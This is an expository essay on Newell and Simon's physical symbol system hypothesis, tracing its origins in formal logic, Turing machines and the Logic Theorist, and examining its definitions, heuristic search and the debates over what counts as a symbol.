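# The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis and Its Assumptions of Discreteness, Determinism and Static Structure

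## How formal logic and the computer led to symbol-processing programs

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis in a lecture in Minneapolis on 20 October 1975, when they jointly received the Turing Award from the Association for Computing Machinery. The association's journal published the lecture in March 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. The hypothesis is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ..." A physical symbol system is, roughly, a machine that stores symbols, builds larger structures out of them and runs processes that change those structures. Computers are physical symbol systems, and Newell and Simon believed that people are too.

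Roboticists later objected that the hypothesis assumes a world made of separate units and a symbol system that is deterministic and unchanging. Whether Newell and Simon assumed any of that depends on what they meant by a symbol. They arrived at that meaning through mathematical logic, then the first computers, and then a theorem-proving program of their own.

Newell (1927–1992) studied physics at Stanford and left graduate mathematics at Princeton after a year for the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, describe the laboratory where he worked, a full-scale mock-up of an air defence station in which researchers studied how crews decided whether to send up planes. The laboratory had no real radar, so Newell and Cliff Shaw, an actuary turned programmer, used an IBM calculating machine to simulate radar blips and print them as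 maps. Producing maps instead of sums taught both men that computers could process symbols as well as numbers. Simon, who came to the laboratory as a consultant in 1952, learned the same thing from their program. Shaw did not share the award, but Newell and Simon warmly acknowledged him in their lecture as the third member of the team in the late 1950s.

### From the symbol game to the stored program

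Newell and Simon begin their history with formal logic. Gottlob Frege, and after him Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, set out to capture the basic notions of mathematics in logic and to put proof on a secure footing. They deliberately left meaning out, so the symbols in their logic stood for nothing. Rules determined which new rows of symbols could be written down from old ones, and logicians often called this a "symbol game". For example, anyone who has "p" and "p implies q" may write "q", whether p is read as a statement about rain or about arithmetic. This made each step of an argument something anybody could check. But the rules only fixed which steps were legal, not which ones to take, so finding a proof still took a person.

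In the 1930s the British mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract machine that could manipulate symbols by rule without a person. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into cells, and a control unit that is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step it reads the mark in one cell, and that mark and the current state determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Augusto (2021), in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*, gives the example of a machine that adds 2 and 3. The tape holds two 1s, a blank and three 1s. The machine moves right over the first two 1s, writes a 1 in the blank, continues to the first empty cell after the last 1, steps back, erases that last 1 and halts. After eight steps five 1s remain, and the machine has added the numbers without any understanding of what a number is.

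Turing's larger result was that a single universal machine can do the work of all the others. Given a tape with a coded description of another Turing machine, followed by that machine's input, it produces whatever the other machine would have produced. Emil Post and Alonzo Church started from quite different notions at about the same time and reached equivalent results. That convergence is part of why Newell and Simon trust that these models capture the essentials of information processing. They call this stage "automatic formal symbol manipulation".

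Newell and Simon find designation missing from the Turing machine. In their sense, an expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. A 1 on Turing's tape gives the machine no such access to anything. The data are inert, and Newell and Simon think they had to be for Turing to reduce computation to a physical process. They also note that theorists competed to make the control unit as small as possible without losing universality. As far as Newell and Simon knew, nobody had tried letting the unit gain new states as it ran, or had considered that it might hold most of a system's knowledge.

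The stored program followed in the mid-1940s. ENIAC, an earlier electronic computer, had only twenty registers, or slots for numbers, so it had no room to keep a program alongside its data. Once machines had more memory, engineers could put the program there too, and the machine could then read and alter its own instructions like any other data. Turing's universal machine could already do this in principle, since its tape holds descriptions and data side by side. Newell and Simon use the term interpretation for carrying out a process that an expression designates. They credit Turing with the idea that a machine could run from a description, and the stored program with the idea that a system could run from its own data. But there was still no general way for a pattern in memory to stand for something else.

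### The Logic Theorist

Newell wanted to make a computer do something that people would call thinking, and he wanted to start with chess. In November 1954 he heard Oliver Selfridge talk about a pattern-recognition program, and Laird and Rosenbloom report that he called the experience a conversion. By the next year he had designed a chess program, but computers then had too little memory for it. He moved to Pittsburgh to work with Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and used the telephone and teletype to reach Shaw and RAND's computer. The three of them looked for a simpler problem.

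Newell and Simon tried geometry first but soon gave it up, according to *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026), to avoid having to simulate diagrams and visual perception. Symbolic logic required neither, and Simon happened to own a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Whitehead and Russell had derived mathematics from logic. Switching to logic made the problem manageable, but it also meant that the first major symbol-processing program worked in a domain that contains only symbols.

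The Logic Theorist took in a formula from the second chapter of *Principia*, which deals with whole statements joined by words such as "not", "or" and "implies". It had five axioms to draw on, plus the theorems that came earlier in the chapter. It worked backwards from the formula, by three methods:

- Substitution: put other expressions in place of the variables in an axiom or known theorem until it matches the formula.
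- Detachment: to prove q, find a known theorem of the form "p implies q" and take p as the new problem.
- Chaining: to prove "p implies r", find a known theorem "p implies q" and take "q implies r" as the new problem, or do the same from the other end.

The program applied the same methods to each new problem, so the search branched. The simplest case is the first theorem it proved on a machine, Theorem 2.01, which says that if p implies its own falsehood, then p is false. One axiom is "(A or A) implies A". Substituting "not p" for A gives "(not p or not p) implies not p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not p or q", so the part in brackets means "p implies not p", and the whole formula is Theorem 2.01.

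Other proofs required solving several subproblems, and the program was not guaranteed to find any of these proofs. Its designers gave it heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but sometimes fail. The abstract of the 1956 RAND report *The Logic Theory Machine* contrasts these with the systematic algorithms of ordinary computing and likens them to methods observed in human problem-solving. That resemblance mattered to Newell and Simon at least as much as the proofs, because they wanted a theory of how people think.

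Simon worked through the Logic Theorist by hand on 15 December 1955, before it ran on a computer. In January he told a class that "over Christmas Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine". His wife, his children and some graduate students then acted out the program's parts. It produced its first proof by computer on 9 August 1956, on RAND's JOHNNIAC. In subsequent experiments, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*. For a later theorem, 2.85, it found a shorter proof than the one Whitehead and Russell had printed. Russell "responded with delight" when Simon showed it to him.

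The program proved 38 of the 52 theorems, but for each one it could use all the earlier theorems, including those it had failed to prove, so an early failure did not make later theorems harder to prove. The score was also lower than Newell and Simon forecast in May 1956, when their hand simulations led them to expect that the program would prove the chapter's theorems. The score has held up well in a later test. Moews transcribed the code that the group published in 1956, which no computer is known to have run before, repaired it and ran it on the same 52 theorems. The repaired program proved 40. Moews and Shrager describe the repairs. One routine looped forever because it kept replacing a variable with an expression that contained the same variable, and the published program could recognise that a proof existed but could not print one. A version that Einar Stefferud wrote for teaching in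 1963 proved 33, plus two more with questionable proofs.

People often call the Logic Theorist the first artificial intelligence program. Shrager (2026), in an earlier paper also titled *Executable Archaeology*, points out that Arthur Samuel's checkers program was a couple of years older and also used heuristics. Samuel wanted a machine that played checkers, whereas Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to model human thought across many domains, and that aim matters more to the history of the hypothesis than which program came first.

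### Lists, and symbols that lead somewhere

Newell, Shaw and Simon had to invent a language for the program. Computers in 1956 worked on numbers, and programmers mostly wrote in machine code. A theorem-prover, however, constantly creates, takes apart and discards expressions, and nobody can know in advance how many there will be or how long they will get. They called the language the Information Processing Language, or IPL, and developed it through several versions.

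The basic data structure of the Information Processing Language (IPL) is the list. In the version that first ran on JOHNNIAC, each item in a list was a pair of addresses packed into one word of memory. An address is the number of a place in memory, which the machine uses to find what is stored there. One address leads to the item's content, and the other leads to the next item. The content may be another list, so lists can nest to any depth. A running program can lengthen a list, shorten it, or join it to another.

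Newell and Simon trace the modern symbol to list processing. An address is a physical pattern that gives the machine access to something other than itself, which is what they mean by designation. They recall colleagues asking which list finally held the actual bits of data. There were no such bits, "only symbols that designated yet other symbol structures". They concede that programmers had always used addresses to reach data, and that some machines with drum memories already ran linked programs. The new idea was to treat designation and changeable structure as the basis of computing, whatever the hardware. Before this, they say, people had seen the computer's memory as a fixed structure whose contents changed. This bears on the later charge that symbol systems are static, since for Newell and Simon the whole point of the invention was that a program could build new structures while running.

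In a list, though, a symbol in memory designates another place in the same memory. The 1976 definition of designation also covers objects outside the machine, but list processing does not explain how a symbol can designate a chair.

The last stage is LISP, the programming language that John McCarthy developed between 1958 and 1960. IPL looked like instructions for a particular, rather awkward machine. McCarthy turned lists into a formal system whose only structures were nested bracketed expressions, and showed that it was equivalent to the other universal schemes of computation. Shrager, who wrote a new interpreter for IPL to run the Logic Theorist, thinks that IPL had essentially everything LISP has except a single notation for programs and data, and automatic reclaiming of memory that a program no longer needs, which IPL programmers had to do by hand. With LISP, the idea of a symbol system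 no longer depended on any one machine, and Newell and Simon remark that their own definition of a symbol system is closely related to LISP.

Newell and Simon's history is slanted, since they helped invent list processing and treat it as the turning point. (The award citation says more cautiously that they were "apparently" its inventors.) They say that only Turing's step came from theory. The stored program grew out of experience with ENIAC, list processing out of the effort to write intelligent programs, and LISP out of experience with lists. They conclude that the concept of a symbol was discovered by building machines and watching what they do, and that any claim about symbols and intelligence must also be tested against evidence.

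### A law of qualitative structure

Newell and Simon therefore explain what kind of claim they are making. Every science, they argue, has a few short, very general statements about what its objects basically are, and these set the terms for its detailed work. They call such statements laws of qualitative structure. Their first example is the cell doctrine in biology, which holds that the cell is the basic building block of all living organisms. The doctrine did not originally include anything about a nucleus or a membrane, but it led biologists to study cells, where they later found both. Another example, still recent in 1975, is plate tectonics, which holds that the earth's surface is a few dozen huge moving plates. Geologists accepted it only once it had explained a number of related details, such as the matching plants, animals and rock layers of West Africa and north-eastern South America.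 Atomism also began as a qualitative law but soon became an exact quantitative theory, because there are so few kinds of atom. Newell and Simon did not expect this to happen with symbol systems. They said their generalisations had more the flavour of geology than of theoretical physics.

The hypothesis is that intelligent systems will be found within one class, physical symbol systems. It includes no numerical prediction or mechanism. Newell and Simon offer no proof, say that it could be false, and accept only evidence about the natural world for or against it.

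The germ theory of disease is the example that fits least well. Many diseases are not caused by germs, but Newell and Simon hold that the theory is still just as important, because it gives doctors a certain kind of cause to look for, even if they won't always find it. A hypothesis about intelligence could likewise suggest where to look first. But Newell and Simon's own hypothesis is stricter, because they claim that symbol systems are necessary for general intelligence. If so, every generally intelligent thing must be a symbol system, and a single clear exception would refute the claim, just as an organism without cells would refute the cell doctrine.

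## What a physical symbol system is

Anyone looking for such an exception needs to know exactly what counts as a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon define the term in less than a page of their lecture, and the school equation 5X + 3 = 2X + 12 can illustrate most of the definition.

### Symbols, tokens and expressions

A symbol is a physical pattern, such as an ink mark on paper or a pattern of voltages in a computer, that can occur as a component of an expression. A token is one occurrence of a symbol, so the equation contains one symbol X but two tokens of it. An expression, which Newell and Simon also call a symbol structure, consists of tokens that stand in some physical relation, such as being next to each other. Both 5X and the whole equation are expressions. The relation matters as much as the tokens, since 5X + 3 and 3X + 5 contain the same symbols in a different order. The relation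 is position on paper and, in a list-processing program, the chain of addresses that leads from one item to the next.

A physical symbol system needs both expressions and processes that act on them to produce other expressions. A page of algebra has no such processes, so it is not a symbol system. Newell and Simon list four kinds of process: creation, modification, reproduction and destruction. A program that copies an equation, removes a 3 from the copy and then erases the original uses all of these except creation. A physical symbol system is therefore a machine whose collection of expressions changes as it runs. Newell and Simon add that it exists in a world that contains more than those expressions.

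Newell and Simon chose the word "physical" for two reasons. Symbol systems obey the laws of physics, so engineers can build them out of ordinary components. Newell and Simon also wanted a concept that covers more than human symbols such as words and numerals. *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Newell's paper for the first conference on cognitive science, defines symbols entirely by their place in such a system. It is therefore a further hypothesis, and possibly a false one, that the symbols people use every day are symbols of this kind.

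Anderson and Perlis (2002) remark in *Symbol Systems* that it would be hard to name any physical thing that the definition rules out as a symbol. A pebble can be a symbol if some machine uses it as one. So if the hypothesis excludes anything, it does so through what it requires the whole system to be able to do.

### Designation and interpretation

An expression designates an object if it gives the system access to the object, so that the system can act on it or respond to it. In an example Augusto adapts from Newell, someone who believes that the cat is on the mat steps over the mat to avoid hurting the cat. The belief designates the cat because it makes the person's steps depend on where the cat is, even in the dark.

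In 1980 Newell added that designation is relative to a process. X designates Y for a process P if P, when it takes X as input, behaves in a way that depends on Y. The belief about the cat designates the cat for the process that guides walking, but not for digestion. Newell also explained that designation works over time because the system records something about an object, and a later process takes the record as input and behaves accordingly. The definition leaves it unclear whether the belief still designates the cat if the cat has since left. The person still steps over the mat, but the behaviour now depends only on where the cat used to be.

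A harder case is Genghis, Rodney Brooks's six-legged walking robot. Genghis has two numbers for each leg, one for how far forward it is and one for how high. A controller keeps adding up the six forward numbers and sends the sum to every leg, so that when one leg swings forward the others move back slightly. By Newell and Simon's 1976 wording, a leg's number designates the leg, since the robot uses the number to move the leg and adjust the others. Anderson and Perlis think this stretches the term too far. They see the numbers as direct causal links to the legs, and object that such states neither denote anything nor combine systematically with others into larger structures. They do accept a state in Pengi, a program that plays a video game, which stands for "the bee that is chasing me". Their objection about combination is the stronger one, because Newell and Simon's symbols are by definition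 components of expressions, whereas whether the numbers denote anything is the point in dispute.

Interpretation is the special case in which the expression designates a process and the system carries that process out. Any ordinary computer does this when it runs a program, and nothing inside the machine has to understand the instructions. *Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) describes how this works. A register in the processor holds the address of the next instruction, which the processor fetches from memory and decodes. The left part of the instruction selects a basic operation, such as addition. The right part is another address, and the processor fetches whatever is there and applies the operation to it. Then it moves on to the next instruction.

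Anderson and Perlis give "pull the chain" as an example of an expression that is both a sentence and a process. A computer can copy the sentence or count its words without interpreting it, while a robot with an arm can interpret it by pulling the chain. If a computer without an arm sends the sentence to a person, who then pulls the chain, it is less clear whether the computer has interpreted it. Newell and Simon require the system to execute its own processes, so the answer depends on whether the person is part of the system. Their definition does not specify where a system ends.

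Critics have discussed designation much more than interpretation. According to Rutgers' *Lecture 2 Quotes*, this overlooks something that particularly excited Newell and Simon. Designation lets a system hold information about the world, and interpretation lets it use that information in an open-ended way.

### Five further requirements

Newell and Simon add five requirements, which they had room to state only briefly:

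- A symbol can designate any expression whatever, and nothing about the symbol fixes in advance which one. This freedom applies only to single symbols. Once X stands for 3, nobody is free to choose what 5X + 3 stands for.
- For every process that the machine can carry out, there is an expression that designates it.
- The machine has processes for creating any expression and for changing any expression in any way.
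- Expressions are stable. Each one lasts until a process explicitly changes or deletes it, which bears on the later charge that symbol systems are static.
- The number of expressions that the system can hold is essentially unbounded.

A basic pocket calculator fails most of these requirements. It has digits and processes that work on them, but it has no expression for "add" that it could store, copy or alter, and it holds only a few numbers at a time. A machine that has an expression for each of its processes and can freely build new expressions can write down a procedure it has never followed and then follow it. It can also revise its existing procedures. Anderson and Perlis attribute to Newell the idea that this is what makes learning possible, because a system that can represent its own behaviour can change it.

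No real machine meets the last requirement literally, because its memory eventually runs out. Newell's later wording, which Augusto summarises, requires only enough memory and enough symbols.

### Newell's example machine

In 1980 Newell made this more precise by defining a small symbol system. Augusto lists its parts as a memory, a control, a set of operators, an input and an output. The memory holds expressions. The operators include Assign, which sets what a symbol designates, and Copy, which duplicates an expression. A program is also an expression, or a collection of them, and the control interprets its parts one after another. The operators and the control never change, while the contents of memory change constantly. Newell and his colleagues later called the fixed part of such a system its architecture.

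Newell then showed that this machine is equivalent to a universal machine, as UCSD's student *Reading guide* to the paper explains. Since a universal Turing machine can imitate every other machine, he only had to show that the new machine can imitate any Turing machine.

A system that meets the five requirements can easily simulate a Turing machine. It can represent each cell of the tape as an expression containing the cell's mark and symbols that designate the cells on either side. Two more expressions record the current state and the current cell. The Turing machine's rules are also expressions, such as "in state 2, on reading 1, write a blank, move left and go to state 3". A program looks up the rule for the current state and mark, writes the new mark, follows the symbol that designates the next cell, and repeats. At the end of the tape it creates another cell, which it can always do if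 the number of expressions is unbounded. Cells keep their marks after the program moves on because expressions are stable.

Newell also argued the converse, that every universal machine is a physical symbol system. Anderson and Perlis explain that a machine can simulate any other machine only if it can take a description of that machine as data, and the description has to be a symbolic expression. Every universal machine must therefore have expressions that designate, and Newell concluded that universal machines and physical symbol systems are the same class. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1981) describes symbol systems as universal computational systems "viewed from a different angle". If he is right, the hypothesis implies that only universal systems can be generally intelligent.

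LISP was already close to a pure symbol system, so Newell's machine was not exotic. Port's *`Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition* quotes Newell complaining that artificial intelligence researchers attributed the popularity of such languages to ease of programming and missed the theoretical point.

### Solving an equation by search

A universal machine can in principle run any program, including a useless one. Newell and Simon therefore propose another law, the heuristic search hypothesis, to explain how symbol systems act intelligently. They hold that solutions to problems are symbol structures, and that a system finds them by search, generating structures and modifying them until one is a solution.

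On this view, stating a problem means designating a test for solutions and a generator of candidate solutions. Newell and Simon use this to answer a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks how anyone can look for something they do not know, since they would not recognise it if they found it. Someone can have a test for a solution before they can generate one. For example, chess players can all recognise checkmate, but nobody knows a procedure that directly generates winning moves.

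For 5X + 3 = 2X + 12, the test accepts any expression of the form X = E, where E is a number that makes 5E + 3 equal to 2E + 12. A crude generator could try 0, 1, 2 and so on, and succeed on the fourth try. But if the 12 were a 13, the answer would be 10/3 and this generator would run forever.

Newell and Simon describe a better generator for equations of this type. It compares the current expression with the form X = E, finds a difference and removes it, using only changes that leave the solution the same, such as subtracting the same amount from both sides.

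| Current expression | Difference from X = E | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| 5X + 3 = 2X + 12 | There is a 2X on the right | Subtract 2X from both sides |
| 3X + 3 = 12 | There is an extra 3 on the left | Subtract 3 from both sides |
| 3X = 9 | X has a coefficient of 3 | Divide both sides by 3 |
| X = 3 | None | Test: both sides of the original equal 18 |

Each expression in the left column comes from the one above it. "Subtract 2X from both sides" is also an expression, and the system interprets it by carrying out the subtraction. The system uses information that holds for all such equations (which changes are safe) and information that is new at every step (which differences from the goal remain). Newell and Simon use the term "means-ends analysis" for choosing actions that reduce these differences. The method was central to their General Problem Solver, a program from about 1957.

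Newell and Simon admit that this may seem an odd example of search, since it involves no wrong turns. Most problems offer several possible changes at each step, so the number of candidates grows exponentially. With ten options per step, there are a million sequences of six steps. They assume that real systems, whether people or computers, have too little processing power to examine every candidate, so intelligence lies in choosing what to try next. Choosing well is only possible if solutions follow some pattern the system can detect. If solutions were scattered at random, no system could do better than another except by luck.

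More search therefore does not mean more intelligence. Newell and Simon observe that chess programs sometimes examined a million branches or more, whereas grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred. They attribute this partly to knowledge, and estimate that a master may recognise around 50,000 patterns of pieces and the moves that go with them. However, they underestimated how far speed could make up for less selective search, and wrongly thought that brute force was an unpromising route to good chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining some 200 million positions a second.

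Their account also assumes that somebody has already put the problem into a suitable form. The standard example of why the form matters is a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. The task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. The dominoes therefore can't cover the board, and counting colours instead of placing dominoes shows this with almost no search. Newell conceded in 1981 that nobody had formulated the task of finding such a representation in a way that a program could tackle. In the algebra example, too, the notation and the permitted changes are given in advance. The hypothesis explains how a system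 solves a problem much more clearly than how it finds a good way to pose one.

### Turing machines, formal systems and the language of thought

A Turing machine built for one job, such as adding, is not a physical symbol system because it is not universal. A universal Turing machine is harder to distinguish from a symbol system because it can compute everything that one can. But the two are equivalent only in the results they can eventually reach. To get to a distant cell, a Turing machine must move along its tape one cell at a time, whereas an address in a list leads directly to a distant item. Newell and Simon say their hypothesis is a specific claim about the architecture of intelligent systems, and that it goes far beyond the familiar argument that a universal machine can carry out any computation someone can specify.

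Newell's 1980 result makes that claim harder to maintain. If all universal machines are symbol systems, then so is a universal Turing machine, even though its marks are inert. The two positions can be reconciled if designation can come from how a machine uses its marks and need not be a basic operation. Newell and Simon had said only that Turing's model has no designating symbols "on the surface". But on this reading the hypothesis is a weaker guide to what to look for inside an intelligent system, because the symbols could take almost any form.

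The symbols in an uninterpreted formal system, like the logicians' symbol game, designate nothing, and the system takes no steps by itself. A symbol system can run a formal system, as the Logic Theorist did. The letter p in one of its formulas stood for nothing in particular, but the addresses linking the formula's parts did designate, because they gave the program access to those parts.

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an inner language whose sentences have grammatical structure and meaning. On this view, a person believes that it is raining when they have an inner sentence that means this and works as a belief, for example by leading them to take an umbrella. A physical symbol system need not have beliefs. For example, a computer running LISP is a physical symbol system. Fodor's theory also requires inner sentences that can be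 true or false, while Newell and Simon define designation only by access and behaviour. Somebody could therefore accept that the brain is a physical symbol system and still deny that any of its symbols means "rain". Newell and Simon, unlike Fodor, require that there can be an expression for every process the system can carry out.

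## The claim that symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for intelligence

The hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...". This goes beyond the definition of such a system, which does not mention intelligence and can be met by a computer that only sorts addresses. Newell and Simon explain each part of the phrase.

Newell and Simon use "necessary" to mean that any system that exhibits general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They use "sufficient" to mean that every such system, if it is large enough, "can be organized further to exhibit general intelligence." The address-sorting computer therefore doesn't have to be intelligent, as long as somebody could program it, or a larger one, to be.

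"General intelligent action" has the same scope as human action. It means that in any real situation, the system can behave in a way that suits its ends and adapts to the demands of its environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity." This definition covers only behaviour, so the hypothesis leaves open whether an intelligent machine would be conscious. Newell and Simon also set no exact threshold and say that intelligence is not all or nothing, so two people could agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent.

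Necessity and sufficiency need different evidence. One clear case of an intelligent system that is not a symbol system would refute necessity, just as one organism not made of cells would refute the cell doctrine. No single failure can refute sufficiency, because a better program might succeed. But one successful program would nearly establish it, because symbol systems are universal machines, and any other symbol system with enough memory could run the same program, though perhaps too slowly.

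### Sufficiency in principle and in practice

One argument for sufficiency requires no experiments. Physical symbol systems are universal, so they can carry out any computation that somebody can specify. A brain is a physical object that obeys physical laws, so presumably some computation can reproduce what it does as accurately as anyone needs. A physical symbol system that runs this computation would act as intelligently as the brain's owner.

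The argument's weak point is its assumption that a computation can reproduce whatever the brain does, which the theory of computation does not establish. Newell and Simon mention that people often make this argument "on general grounds of physical determinism", but they don't rely on it. They want to make a claim about how intelligent systems work, and the argument would be just as good if the computation simulated every atom in the brain.

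Universality also places no limit on how long a computation takes. A chess program that considers 30 moves at each turn and looks ten turns ahead must examine about 590 trillion sequences. At a million sequences a second, it would need almost 19 years to choose a move. Newell and Simon include limits of speed in their definition of general intelligent action, so a system that finds the right answer years late does not qualify. In *The Hearts of Symbols*, the computer scientist David Touretzky (1993) goes further and calls the equivalence of all universal machines irrelevant to cognitive science, because it leaves out the limits on a mind's resources, the need to respond in real time, and the question of what neurons can implement.

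Universality also does not help anyone find the right program. A list of all possible programs would include it, if it exists, but nobody could pick it out. Researchers wrote a program, ran it, saw where it failed and wrote another. Newell and Simon observe that many of the programs worked in a similar way, by generating candidates and testing them. By their account of search, researchers could do better than chance only if the possible programs followed some pattern they could detect.

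Newell and Simon therefore support the sufficiency claim with programs that worked. They compare the method to early tests of the germ theory, in which a researcher picked a disease and looked for its germ. Artificial intelligence researchers picked a task that requires intelligence and tried to write a program for it. They began with puzzles, games, scheduling and simple induction, and by 1975 they had written scores of such programs, if not hundreds. The first chess programs counted as successes if they played legally and with some sign of purpose. Later ones played as well as human beginners, and within ten or fifteen years they competed with serious amateurs. Other researchers had moved on to language, speech, visual scenes and hand-eye coordination. Newell and Simon wrote that if the hypothesis had limits, these "have not yet become apparent."

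Later in the same lecture, though, Newell and Simon say that few programs solved problems at an expert level. The best-known exceptions were Samuel's checkers program and DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. They also say that programs that had to deal with complex perception, such as visual scene recognisers, speech understanders and robots that move about in real space and time, were nowhere near human level. They attribute part of the human advantage to the eye and ear, which have built-in structures that process many signals in parallel.

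This explanation is plausible, but it fits poorly with their account of search, which treats a system with limited resources as though it did one thing at a time. It also leaves a large gap in the evidence for sufficiency, because "any real situation" includes crossing a crowded room, and the programs of 1975 performed worst on such tasks.

Even a complete set of specialised programs would not amount to general intelligence. Newell and Simon say it would be "surprising and unappealing" if the programs had nothing in common except being symbol systems. Researchers had therefore started to look for mechanisms that work across many tasks, and the General Problem Solver was perhaps the first program designed for this purpose.

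### Necessity and the General Problem Solver

The General Problem Solver, which followed shortly after the Logic Theorist, separated its problem-solving method from knowledge about any particular subject. The method was means-ends analysis, the same step-by-step removal of differences used to solve 5X + 3 = 2X + 12.

The method can also apply outside algebra, for example to the logic exercise of turning "R and (not P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" using only the rules of logic.

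1. R comes first but should come last. A rule allows "A and B" to become "B and A", which gives "(not P implies Q) and R".
2. The bracket contains "implies" but should contain "or". A rule allows "not A implies B" to become "A or B", which gives "(P or Q) and R".
3. P and Q are in the wrong order. A rule allows "A or B" to become "B or A", which gives "(Q or P) and R".

Someone solving this problem on paper might mutter that the R is on the wrong side and then look for a rule that moves it. The remark shows a difference the person has noticed and a goal they have set. Newell and Simon's group recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, and called the records protocols. Many of the General Problem Solver's basic mechanisms came from close analysis of these protocols. Psychologists could then compare the program's steps with the steps people reported.

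The main evidence for necessity comes from research on human thought. Humans are the best-known intelligent system, so Newell and Simon ask whether a symbol system can explain how they think. They report considerable success over twenty years, with symbol-processing models coming to dominate research on problem solving, concept learning and long-term memory.

However, a good model of a process does not have to be the same kind of thing as the process. A computer can simulate a hurricane, and nobody concludes that the hurricane manipulates symbols. If symbol systems are universal, they can simulate anything computable, so their ability to simulate people is unsurprising whatever goes on in people's heads. The think-aloud studies give stronger evidence because they compare the intermediate steps as well as the answers. A program that sets the same goals as a person, in the same order, is a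 much better guide to the person's thinking than one that only reaches the same solution. But a fair test of a mechanism needs different protocols from the ones that suggested it. Newell and Simon accept that psychologists must run experiments to find out whether the models are true of people.

Thinking aloud also favours the parts of thought that people can put into words. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, note that people are aware of whom they have just recognised, but not of the processes that led to the recognition. They don't see this as a problem for the hypothesis, because a symbol doesn't have to be conscious. Their example is EPAM, a program that simulates recognition. It applies a series of tests to a symbolic description of what a person perceives, and each test narrows down what the thing could be. EPAM shows that a symbol system could do the unconscious part, but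 the evidence that people do it this way has to be less direct, since nobody can report the steps.

A claim about humans is also narrower than a claim about intelligence in general. In the passages that Port quotes from 1980, Newell states the hypothesis as the claim that "humans are instances of physical symbol systems". The 1976 version covers every generally intelligent system, including any that nobody has met or built yet. Proving the 1980 claim would show that one intelligent species is a symbol system, but necessity would still be an extrapolation from a single case.

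### The absence of rival theories

Newell and Simon's third piece of evidence supports necessity by elimination. They say that nobody had a specific competing account of how intelligence works in people or machines. They consider behaviourism, which explains behaviour by learned links between stimuli and responses, and Gestalt theory, which holds that people perceive and think in organised wholes. In their view, neither school of psychology had shown that its mechanisms were enough to produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks, or stated its theory as precisely as a program.

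The demand for a working mechanism was reasonable, and it gave symbol systems a real advantage in 1976. But an argument that rests on the absence of rivals holds only until a rival appears. The argument was still fairly strong when Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, judged that pattern classifiers without symbols had not even approached the tasks that symbol-processing models attempted. Touretzky, who worked on neural networks himself, suggested that further progress with them might require building symbols out of networks instead of rejecting symbols.

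Newell and Simon add that the rival theories were so vague that it was "not terribly difficult" to reinterpret them as information processing and absorb them into the hypothesis. They offer this as a weakness of the rivals, but it is also a problem for the hypothesis, because if its supporters can absorb any alternative by redescribing it, no alternative can count against it.

### Symbols or signals

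This problem came up again in the 1990s over Navlab, a robot vehicle built at Carnegie Mellon University, where Simon still worked. In one configuration it steered with ALVINN, a neural network, which is a system of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. ALVINN learned to match video images of the road ahead to what a human driver did. Vera and Simon classified Navlab as a symbolic system. They added in a footnote that they believed the network was symbolic too, but did not argue the point there.

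Touretzky and ALVINN's developer, Dean Pomerleau, accused Vera and Simon of forcing ALVINN into "their already bulging symbolist tent" and stretching the hypothesis past its limits (*Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, 1994). They argued that Vera and Simon had stopped distinguishing symbols from signals. A signal can be any quantity that carries information through a system, such as the brightness of one point in a video image.

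If every digitised signal counts as a symbol, the sufficiency claim is only that some digital machine could be intelligent. Touretzky and Pomerleau point out that this follows from computational universality for anyone who does not believe in a non-physical mind. The necessity claim becomes almost as easy to defend, because every animal with a brain sends signals along its nerves. The hypothesis would then be about as useful as a cell doctrine in which "cell" meant any small piece of matter.

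The alternative is to reserve the word "symbol" for patterns that stand for something and combine into larger structures. Touretzky had already taken this position in 1993, when he defined symbols as the things "whose composition produces systematic, combinatorial representations." He applied this definition to a program by Terry Regier that learned from simple cartoons to recognise spatial relations such as "above". The program outputs a 1 when one object is above the other. Touretzky thinks the program contains no symbols, since its output does not combine with anything. A symbol for "above" could occur in both "the ball is above the box" and "the box is above the ball", and a system that used it could treat these as different claims made of the same parts.

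The hypothesis is much stronger on this strict reading, and either the necessity claim or the sufficiency claim could be false. A generally intelligent machine without composable symbols would refute the necessity claim. The sufficiency claim would be in doubt if such symbols, however well organised, were too slow or too crude for perception.

Vera and Simon use the word "symbol" more broadly, to mean a pattern that designates something and that the system can compare with other patterns, behaving differently depending on whether they match. A symbol may designate a sensory stimulus or a movement as well as an object or an idea. They write that it "can as readily consist of the activation of a neuron" as of a tiny magnetic field in a computer. They also count the information in DNA as symbolic.

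Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, distinguishes following an explicit rule from merely behaving in accordance with one, and counts only the explicit rule as symbolic. He observes that anyone can interpret a thermostat as following a rule to turn the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above 70, but the device does not contain that rule. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit. The strip's position depends on the temperature and controls the furnace, so it comes close to designating the temperature by the 1976 wording, but it is not a component of any larger expression. A computer that stores the rule as an expression can copy it or add "unless a window is open", which the thermostat cannot do.

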